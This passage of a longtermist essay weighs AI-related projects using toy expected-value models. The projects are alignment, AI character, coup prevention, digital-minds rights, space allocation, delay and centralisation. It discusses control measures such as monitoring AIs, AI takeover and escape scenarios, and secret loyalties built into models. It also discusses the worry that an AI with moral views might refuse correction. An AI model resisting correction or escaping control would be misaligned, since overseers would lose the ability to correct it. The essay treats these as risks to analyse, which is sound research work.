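With the sceptical numbers, an hour spent preventing catastrophe does about five times as much good as an hour spent improving the future, but with the favourable numbers it does only about 1/18,000 as much. The two results differ by a factor of almost 100,000, even though neither set uses a value that MacAskill and Trammell would rule out.

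Their illustrative figures of 0.8 and 0.1 give a less extreme answer. Without adjusting for which worlds get saved, the next hour of work on F is worth between 3.6 and 360 times as much as an hour of work on S. If work on F is only ten times as neglected, work on S is the better choice only if work on F is more than 360 times less tractable. Someone who shared Manheim's doubts could believe that it is, particularly if they were barely more than 50% confident about which changes would help.

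Even a high ratio applies only to the next hour of work. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra person is inversely proportional to the size of the field. If the field has ten people and the ratio is 3.6, the advantage disappears once the field has grown to about 36 people. If the ratio is 360, the field could grow to about 3,600. On the sceptical numbers, only people much better suited to that work should join. So people whose estimates of the ratio differ by a factor of a hundred can still agree that an eleventh person would be well employed there, as long as their estimates are all above 1.

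## What each aim means for work on AI

Someone who joins the field still has to choose a project. MacAskill thinks the case for improving the future depends on which projects are available, and he lists candidates in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He has not examined them in depth and expects many to be misguided or even harmful.

Most work on AI serves both aims to some degree. This table shows how each kind of work could change the odds of the four end states, what it could improve, and how it could go wrong.

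| Work | Odds it shifts | What it improves | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | From AI takeover to human control | Little directly | Obedient AI helps whoever commands it |
| Choosing AI's values | Away from rule by a few, if AI refuses to help | Every end state with AI in it | AI with strong moral views may resist correction |
| Preventing AI-enabled coups | From rule by a few to a plural order | The balance of power within a plural order | Efforts to stay ahead of autocracies may speed up a race |
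| Legal status of digital minds | Away from AI takeover, if AIs have less reason to rebel | The lives of most future beings | Early political rights could hand control to AIs |
| Allocating space resources | Away from rule by a few | How well people use distant stars | A bad rule could become permanent |
| AI for deliberation | Away from several disasters, through better decisions | Laws, values and bargains | The same tools can manipulate people |
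| Delaying irreversible decisions | Depends on who gains from the delay | Decisions that people make later | Someone who does not wait may take over |

### Obedience and character

Alignment researchers can try to make AI corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down. They can also add controls, such as other AIs that check its actions and alert human staff, so that it cannot do harm even if it tries. MacAskill adds that AI would have less reason to rebel if it disliked risk or could earn money for its work. If these methods succeed, humans are more likely to stay in charge.

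But an obedient AI has to obey someone, and it could replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused to join a coup. The invented values used earlier were 0.02 for an AI takeover, 0.2 for permanent rule by a few people and 0.4 for a lasting plural order. With these values, moving one percentage point of probability from takeover to a plural order gains 0.0038, while moving it to rule by a few gains 0.0018. Alignment research therefore helps in both cases, but it is worth about half as much if a few people end up giving the orders.

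Value-alignment means giving an AI good aims of its own. MacAskill compares AI advisers to a president's staff, who can push back against a bad plan or say whatever the president wants to hear. MacAskill would like AIs to be unsure about morality and to want whatever turns out to be right. A slightly mistaken way of reasoning about morality may correct itself, whereas an AI with a slightly mistaken moral view will probably try to preserve that view.

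MacAskill doubts that companies will build such AIs, because they want models that make predictable judgements and avoid controversy. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, MacAskill favours a middle course in which AIs have prosocial drives and help users reflect, but do not promote a particular moral view.

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that a handful of companies, and a few people within each, currently decide how AIs use their discretion. The examples in Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* range from an attempted coup to a user asking how to vote. Hundreds of millions of similar answers about voting could matter, even though a single one hardly does. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue that commercial pressure constrains companies only loosely, and that some changes require little sacrifice and do a lot of good.

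MacAskill and Davidson trace some of the recent interest in AI character to Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how the companies want their models to behave. To find out whether such a document makes a takeover or a coup less likely, someone would have to test how the models actually behave, for example when a simulated general orders them to help arrest a parliament.

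### Preventing seizures of power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote a Forethought report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill describes three dangers from that report. A leader could obtain AIs loyal to that leader instead of to an institution. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve everybody. A small group could keep exclusive access to the best AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design.

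Governments could require AIs to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and companies could limit what even their senior executives can do with the most powerful models. Armies could buy AI from several suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty would not compromise every weapon. But preventing coups at home does not stop an existing autocracy from getting ahead. Democracies could speed up their own AI development or restrict exports of chips, but MacAskill warns that this could feed an arms race.

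Preventing coups may also prevent AI takeovers. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI and could not easily use other people to check it, which would give a misaligned system an ideal opportunity. Suppose an attempted coup has a 60% chance of leading to permanent rule by a few, a 20% chance of leading to an AI takeover, and a 20% chance of failing and leaving a plural order in place. Stopping the attempt gains 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 by avoiding rule by a few and 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.076 by avoiding a takeover. Avoiding a takeover therefore accounts for almost two-fifths of the benefit, and that share would count as preventing an existential catastrophe even for someone who did not consider dictatorship one.

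### Digital minds and distant stars

Possible legal arrangements for digital minds range from treating them as property to giving them the same rights as people. MacAskill says he does not know what a good society with both humans and digital minds would look like. He notes that companies already have legal rights, and expects economic arguments for giving capable AI agents similar rights.

Some rights for digital minds are riskier to grant than others. A ban on making them suffer gives them almost no power. A right to be paid for their work gives them some power and also a reason to cooperate, but it would slow AI research by making AI labour more expensive. A right to vote could eventually give them control, because they can copy themselves so quickly. People could therefore protect digital minds from cruelty long before deciding whether they should vote. Even modest protections would put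 the countries that adopted them at a disadvantage, and MacAskill thinks international enforcement would be very difficult.

Space resources matter even before anyone reaches another star. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without attacking them. MacAskill fears that "seizers keepers", where whoever seizes resources keeps them, will become the rule by default and could waste almost all of the value of space.

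Small legal changes might help, such as a new treaty that requires international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system, or that imposes limits only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Such a treaty might meet little resistance now, because governments and companies do not expect rapid expansion into space in the next few decades. For the same reason, a powerful country might ignore the treaty once it conflicted with the country's interests. A permanent allocation could also be unjust in ways nobody has noticed. Equal shares for everyone alive today would leave nothing for future generations or digital minds.

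### Help with thinking and bargaining

AI could improve decisions by checking facts, making forecasts or advising governments, and better decisions could help with all of these problems at once. MacAskill suggests an independent agency that rates AI models on how well they help users form accurate beliefs. He also wants donors to be ready to pay for large amounts of research by AI on long-term strategy as soon as the models are good enough.

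In *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, Cotton-Barratt puts automated negotiation first. An AI that had learned what its user wanted could bargain with other people's AIs over matters too small or too complicated for people to negotiate themselves. A highly truthful AI could also inspect a rival's secrets and confirm that the rival was keeping an agreement, without revealing anything else. Cotton-Barratt gives personal assistants a lower priority because companies will invest in them anyway.

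The same abilities could make propaganda more persuasive, or produce clever arguments for so many false claims that people could not tell which AI to trust. MacAskill guesses that people are more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much, but he offers no measurements. His discussion of voting suggests that good advice will also meet resistance when following it would remove powerful people from their positions. Researchers have known for decades of better voting methods than giving each voter a single choice and electing whoever gets the most votes, but hardly any major institution has adopted them, because a new method would change who holds power.

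### Buying time

*Beyond Existential Risk* distinguishes between delaying a lock-in and improving it. Delay is most attractive when nobody yet knows which decision would be right. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that every law and constitution naturally expires after 19 years, because the Earth belongs to the living.

Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Governments can therefore start a project on temporary terms, but none of Intelsat's members could have used satellites to take over the world before the agreements came up for renewal.

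Slowing AI development would postpone many decisions at once. MacAskill expects the leaders of both the United States and China to dislike an economy that doubles every six months, because it would threaten their positions. Both countries could also gain by sharing the benefits. If 80% of an enormously rich world is nearly as good for a country as all of it, a guaranteed 80% is much better than an 80% chance of everything. However, software improvements are hard to detect, so each side would worry that the other was secretly speeding ahead.

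In an October 2026 piece for Forethought, Avi Parrack argued that the United States could develop AI more slowly without losing its lead over China, because its real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, not a lead of a few months. China might still catch up if it could steal the best models.

Whether delay is worthwhile depends on who gains from it. Suppose a plural order has a 50% probability, rule by a few has a value of 0.2, and a delay would raise the value of a plural order from 0.4 to 0.44 by giving people time to make better laws. That improvement raises expected value by 0.02. But each percentage point of probability that moves from a plural order to rule by a few lowers expected value by 0.01 × (0.44 − 0.2) = 0.0024. The delay therefore does more harm than good if it makes permanent rule by a few more than about eight percentage points likelier. If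 nobody uses the extra time to improve anything, even a small shift makes the delay harmful.

### One AI project or several

Some people want Western governments to merge the most advanced AI work into a single project. This might lower the risk of takeover by reducing the pressure to cut corners, but it would also concentrate power.

Let the subscript b stand for several projects and x for one. As before, P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid one. If catastrophes have zero value, centralising breaks even when P_x × K_x = P_b × K_b, because its existential and trajectory impacts then cancel out. So centralising is worthwhile only if it reduces K by a smaller proportion than 1 − P_b/P_x.

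Suppose that with several projects, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe (P) is 80%. Suppose also that a quarter of the futures without a catastrophe end in permanent rule by a few, worth 0.2, and the rest end in a plural order, worth 0.4. The average value of these futures (K) is then 0.35. If centralising into a single project raises P to 85%, it does more harm than good if K falls by more than 5.9%, to below about 0.329. That happens if the share of these futures under rule by a few rises from 25% to more than about 35%.

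| Single project | P | Share under rule by a few | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong checks on its power | 85% | 30% | 0.0175 | −0.0085 | 0.0090 |
| Weak checks | 85% | 50% | 0.0175 | −0.0425 | −0.0250 |
| Strong checks, small safety gain | 81% | 30% | 0.0035 | −0.0081 | −0.0046 |

If permanent rule by a few does not count as an existential catastrophe, maxipok favours the single project in all three cases, including the two where that project does harm. If it does count, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% with several projects and 0.85 × 0.70 = 59.5% with one well-checked project. Maxipok then narrowly favours several projects, even though the well-checked project is the only version of the single project in the table that improves the future.

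The answer also depends on how bad permanent rule by a few would be. If it were worth 0.35 instead of 0.2, even the project with weak checks would come out ahead, by about 0.009.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging Western AGI projects into one probably wouldn't reduce the risk of takeover by much. Western companies would stop racing one another, but regulation could slow them down without a merger, and competition can encourage companies to expose each other's unsafe systems. Pooling computers might lengthen the American lead and make a pause easier, or it might prompt China to pool its own. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but spies would have more reason to attack it.

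On the other hand, having several projects creates more chances for AI to escape control. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23%. *AI centralization and the One Ring* warns about concentrated power but acknowledges that it may be harder to keep safety standards high when many groups develop AI. One careful company could reduce the danger by finding and sharing an alignment method, but its competitors would still have to use it.

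The effect of centralising on power is easier to predict. If the project had no rivals, fewer outside experts could detect a secret loyalty in its AI, and it would have less reason to sell its best AI to everyone else. Its founders could write checks and balances into its rules, but competition would no longer force the project to keep them. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would be bad on balance for this reason, but it calls the question very uncertain.

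In a multilateral project, each government could resist if another turned authoritarian. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) tentatively favours a coalition of democracies, in case the first project to build AGI gains so much power that it becomes a world government in practice. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold. Including all eight billion people increases it only another 80-fold, and might bring in governments whose citizens are more willing to accept a strong leader.

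The coalition would fix each country's share of the votes, since otherwise a member could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. But fixed shares would become less fair as populations changed, so Forethought wants the arrangement to be temporary.

MacAskill also describes a surprising argument for concentrating decisions. If the value of the future is the product of several factors, getting everything right occasionally can be better than always getting some things right and others wrong. In the toy model with five factors, a single decision-maker who scored the same on every factor would raise the average value of the future from about 0.03 to about 0.17, without changing the average score on any factor.

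This could in principle outweigh the loss in K. But the argument assumes that people who are wise about one question are equally wise about the others, and that those who gain control are no worse than average. It also leaves out trade, which can help a minority with good values only if that minority has some power. MacAskill himself prefers to spread power, partly because people are bad at judging who is responsible enough to have it, especially when judging themselves.

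### Making an AI takeover less bad

Under maxipok, improving the future after an AI takeover has no value if that future still counts as an existential catastrophe, but the formula with many end states includes the benefit.

MacAskill imagines an AI that cares about humanity a little. It might take control without violence, let people govern themselves on Earth, and keep the resources beyond the solar system for itself. It might then use those resources to build a civilisation that flourishes on its own terms rather than something worthless. The same values would help if a pandemic killed everyone and AI carried on alone.

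An AI that has escaped all human control probably hasn't learned the values its designers intended. MacAskill admits that this weakens his argument. Suppose an AI with the intended values would create a future worth 0.3 after a takeover, compared with 0.02 for other AIs, but only one takeover in ten is by an AI with those values. The average value of the future after a takeover then rises by 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.028, to 0.048. If the probability of takeover is 25%, expected value rises by 0.007.

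That is worth about as much as making takeover two percentage points less likely. In the earlier example with four end states, human-controlled futures are worth 0.343 on average, so each percentage point of probability moved from takeover to human control gains about 0.003.

The attempt could also make takeover more likely. Cotton-Barratt calls it a backup, a basic moral education for AIs that people have first tried to make obedient. His main worry is that an AI with moral motives might refuse correction when it thinks its human supervisors are wrong. In the example, the work breaks even if it raises the probability of takeover by 2.4 percentage points:

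| Takeovers in which the good values survive | Increase in the probability of takeover | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | 0.0041 |
| 10% | 4 points | −0.0048 |
| 1% | 1 point | −0.0025 |

Cotton-Barratt wrote that after a couple of years he still had not decided whether the idea was good or bad. It is hard to decide because a change of a few percentage points in these numbers can reverse the sign of the result, and nobody can currently estimate either effect that precisely.

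It may be safer to remove dangerous traits than to add good ones. MacAskill mentions an AI that simulates its enemies to torture them. If one takeover in a hundred would lead to a future worth −5, preventing those futures would raise the average value of a takeover by about 0.05, almost twice as much as the moral education in the example would. Removing spite also seems to give an AI no extra reason to resist correction. Finnveden has proposed research on which personality traits developers can influence and which they should want a misaligned AI to have.

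### Aiming for a good process

Some longtermists would prefer a single goal that covers most of this work. In *Beyond Maxipok*, Cotton-Barratt proposes good reflective governance, in which the people or systems in charge reflect well enough to eventually reach a great future. He reasons that a civilisation has to get many decisions right to come close to the best future, and is extremely unlikely to do so by luck. So nearly all great futures must come from a process that reliably makes good decisions. Such a process would also protect itself and pass control only to equally good successors, which would make it a kind of end state.

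This gives people two targets, avoiding existential catastrophe and reaching good reflective governance. Cotton-Barratt does not want anyone to rush towards the second, because a dictatorship or an AI with worthless goals might reflect carefully and still miss what is valuable. People who commit to a particular process now could also leave out something essential without noticing. He would rather spread habits such as truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity, so that people are better prepared when they have to choose.

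He usually limits detailed planning to less than twenty years ahead, and thinks it is too early to try to reach good reflective governance within that time. If advanced AI could make institutions permanent sooner than that, we may not be able to wait. He also leans towards thinking that good reflection leads to similar moral conclusions, a view Moorhouse and MacAskill dispute. But he needs only the weaker assumption that we currently have no reason to prefer one adequate process to another.

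MacAskill's version is viatopia, a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares society to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but can still get a good education. He rejects designing a utopia because earlier generations' utopias often look terrible to us. He also thinks protopianism, which means solving the most urgent problems one at a time, isn't enough because superintelligence will create many huge problems at once. Viatopia might include material abundance, very low risk of catastrophe, open debate and many possible futures.

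In a comment on the EA Forum version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, Simon asked where the advice would differ from protopianism, since protopians want most of these things too. MacAskill's own example is whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. But his list includes both abundance and safety and doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other.

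Simon suggested that markets might be enough if governments prevented monopolies and taxed harmful side effects. Another commenter, Toby, replied that the first welfare theorem guarantees only that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. That could be true of a world with one very rich person and eight billion miserable ones. Simon agreed that redistribution would also be necessary. Digital minds without legal rights would have nothing to trade, so somebody would have to decide their legal status before markets could reflect their interests.

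The most ambitious proposal is a comprehensive process of reflection. *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk* calls for humanity to examine every consideration that could greatly change what it should do with the future, using human researchers, AI or both. People might begin with a modest process whose first task would be to design a better one. By the essay's rough estimate, at most 100 people work on such ideas, compared with 1,200 on AI safety. Its author does not yet endorse its conclusions.

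One of its calculations shows why raising the value of successful reflection doesn't necessarily favour work on reflection over work on survival. Suppose reflection has a one-in-three chance of succeeding if humanity survives, and success makes the future ten times as good. A surviving future is then worth 1 + (1/3) × 9 = 4 on average, and one more percentage point of success adds 0.09, or 2.25%. If success made the future a million times as good, the same percentage point would add about 3%. The benefit of improving the odds of reflection rises by only a third relative to that of survival, because reflection can succeed only if humanity survives, so survival becomes more valuable too.

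The author suggests guaranteeing everyone on Earth almost any way of life they want, while banning travel beyond the solar system or the galaxy until the reflection is complete. The guarantee might win over people who care little about distant stars. *Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel, 2025) tries to identify whose support such a society would need. But groups that want to settle the stars immediately would have to give up what they value most, and someone would need the power to stop them.

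A religious government, a group of philosophers and an AI company would probably choose different participants and rules of evidence for this process, and each might regard the others' conclusions as a disaster. Whoever enforced the ban could also decide when the reflection was finished, or never declare it finished. The encyclopedic entry *Long reflection* gives the related objection that reducing existential risk may itself require irreversible decisions about global government, space or human enhancement, which people were supposed to postpone. Creating a strong world government is one example. People therefore cannot always make the world safe first and decide what kind of world they want later.

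Viatopia has the same difficulty. MacAskill wants to keep many futures open, but he also wants the institutions that do so to be stable and hard to overturn. If their founders have made a mistake, that stability will make the mistake hard to correct. Regular renewal could help, as long as the members remain free to refuse. They will have that freedom only if, when the renewal date arrives, no single group controls the AI that enforces the rules.
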